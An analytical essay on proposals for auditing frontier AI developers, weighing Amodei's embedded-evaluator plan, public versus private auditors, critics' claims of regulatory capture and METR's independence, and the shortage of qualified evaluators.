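In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers permanently host outside evaluators, who would check whether a company follows its stated practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Another is compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed private organisations, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

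Embedded evaluators can notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as a safety test that staff know is broken. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. But those examiners work for a public authority and the bank can't end the arrangement, whereas METR's place at Anthropic depends on Anthropic's consent. Working in the client's building also doesn't make an auditor more critical, as the Enron case shows.

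Public bodies have legal powers and don't depend on the companies for fees, but they may lack expertise, and their work can be even more secret, as the unpublished US testing framework shows. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, partly because they don't expect governments to have enough skill and agility to do everything themselves. The most workable arrangement is probably for a public body to accredit and assign private auditors and receive their full reports. Embedded evaluators could follow what happens between audits.

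TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objects that audits would depend on subjective judgments. To some extent they would, since two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the Illinois law. Financial auditors also make judgments under published standards, for example about whether a company is likely to survive another year. An audit that only confirmed that documents exist and tests took place would require almost no judgment, but it would be a useless paperwork exercise. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a chance to correct factual errors before an audit's findings are published.

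In September, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called the campaign to "pace" AI a possible "bid for regulatory capture", in which leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without new rules, since lawsuits over harmful products already give them a reason to be careful. He also said METR wasn't independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall column, adds that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can afford and a startup can't.

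The point about costs is weak against the existing laws, because Illinois requires audits only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger against a law that applied to every developer of a large model. Lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Amodei would still keep them, and his November plan leaves companies liable for harm even if they have followed all the new rules.

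METR's own assurance isn't enough to answer Sacks's doubts about it. Full disclosure of its ties to Anthropic would let readers judge whether they are a problem, and an auditor that Anthropic didn't choose would be better still. Capture is also a bigger danger if auditors can stop competitors. According to the Townhall column, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. An auditor who only publishes findings can't keep anyone out of the market, but Amodei's plan would also let the government block some models. Whoever held that power would need to be much more independent of Anthropic than the company's current evaluators are.

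Others think the plan does too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). thezvi supports mandatory testing and auditing but doubts they would have much force unless the law made clear who decides what is good enough.

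All of these arrangements need qualified people, and there aren't many. METR has six employees at Anthropic. Placing a team of that size at each of the five to ten American companies at the frontier would take 30 to 60 people, not counting those needed for yearly audits or for the Commission. That number would be tiny for the accounting profession, but these evaluators need skills that AI companies also want, and barring anyone with recent industry experience would shrink the pool further. The shortage also threatens independence, because METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI and would be hard to replace if it turned out to be too close to either.

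A small team of evaluators can cover more material by having AI do much of the reading, but the AI that METR used at OpenAI made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations pool their specialists, and Uuk wants the Commission to fund training and independent evaluators. Training takes time, though, and Illinois's first audits are due in 2028.
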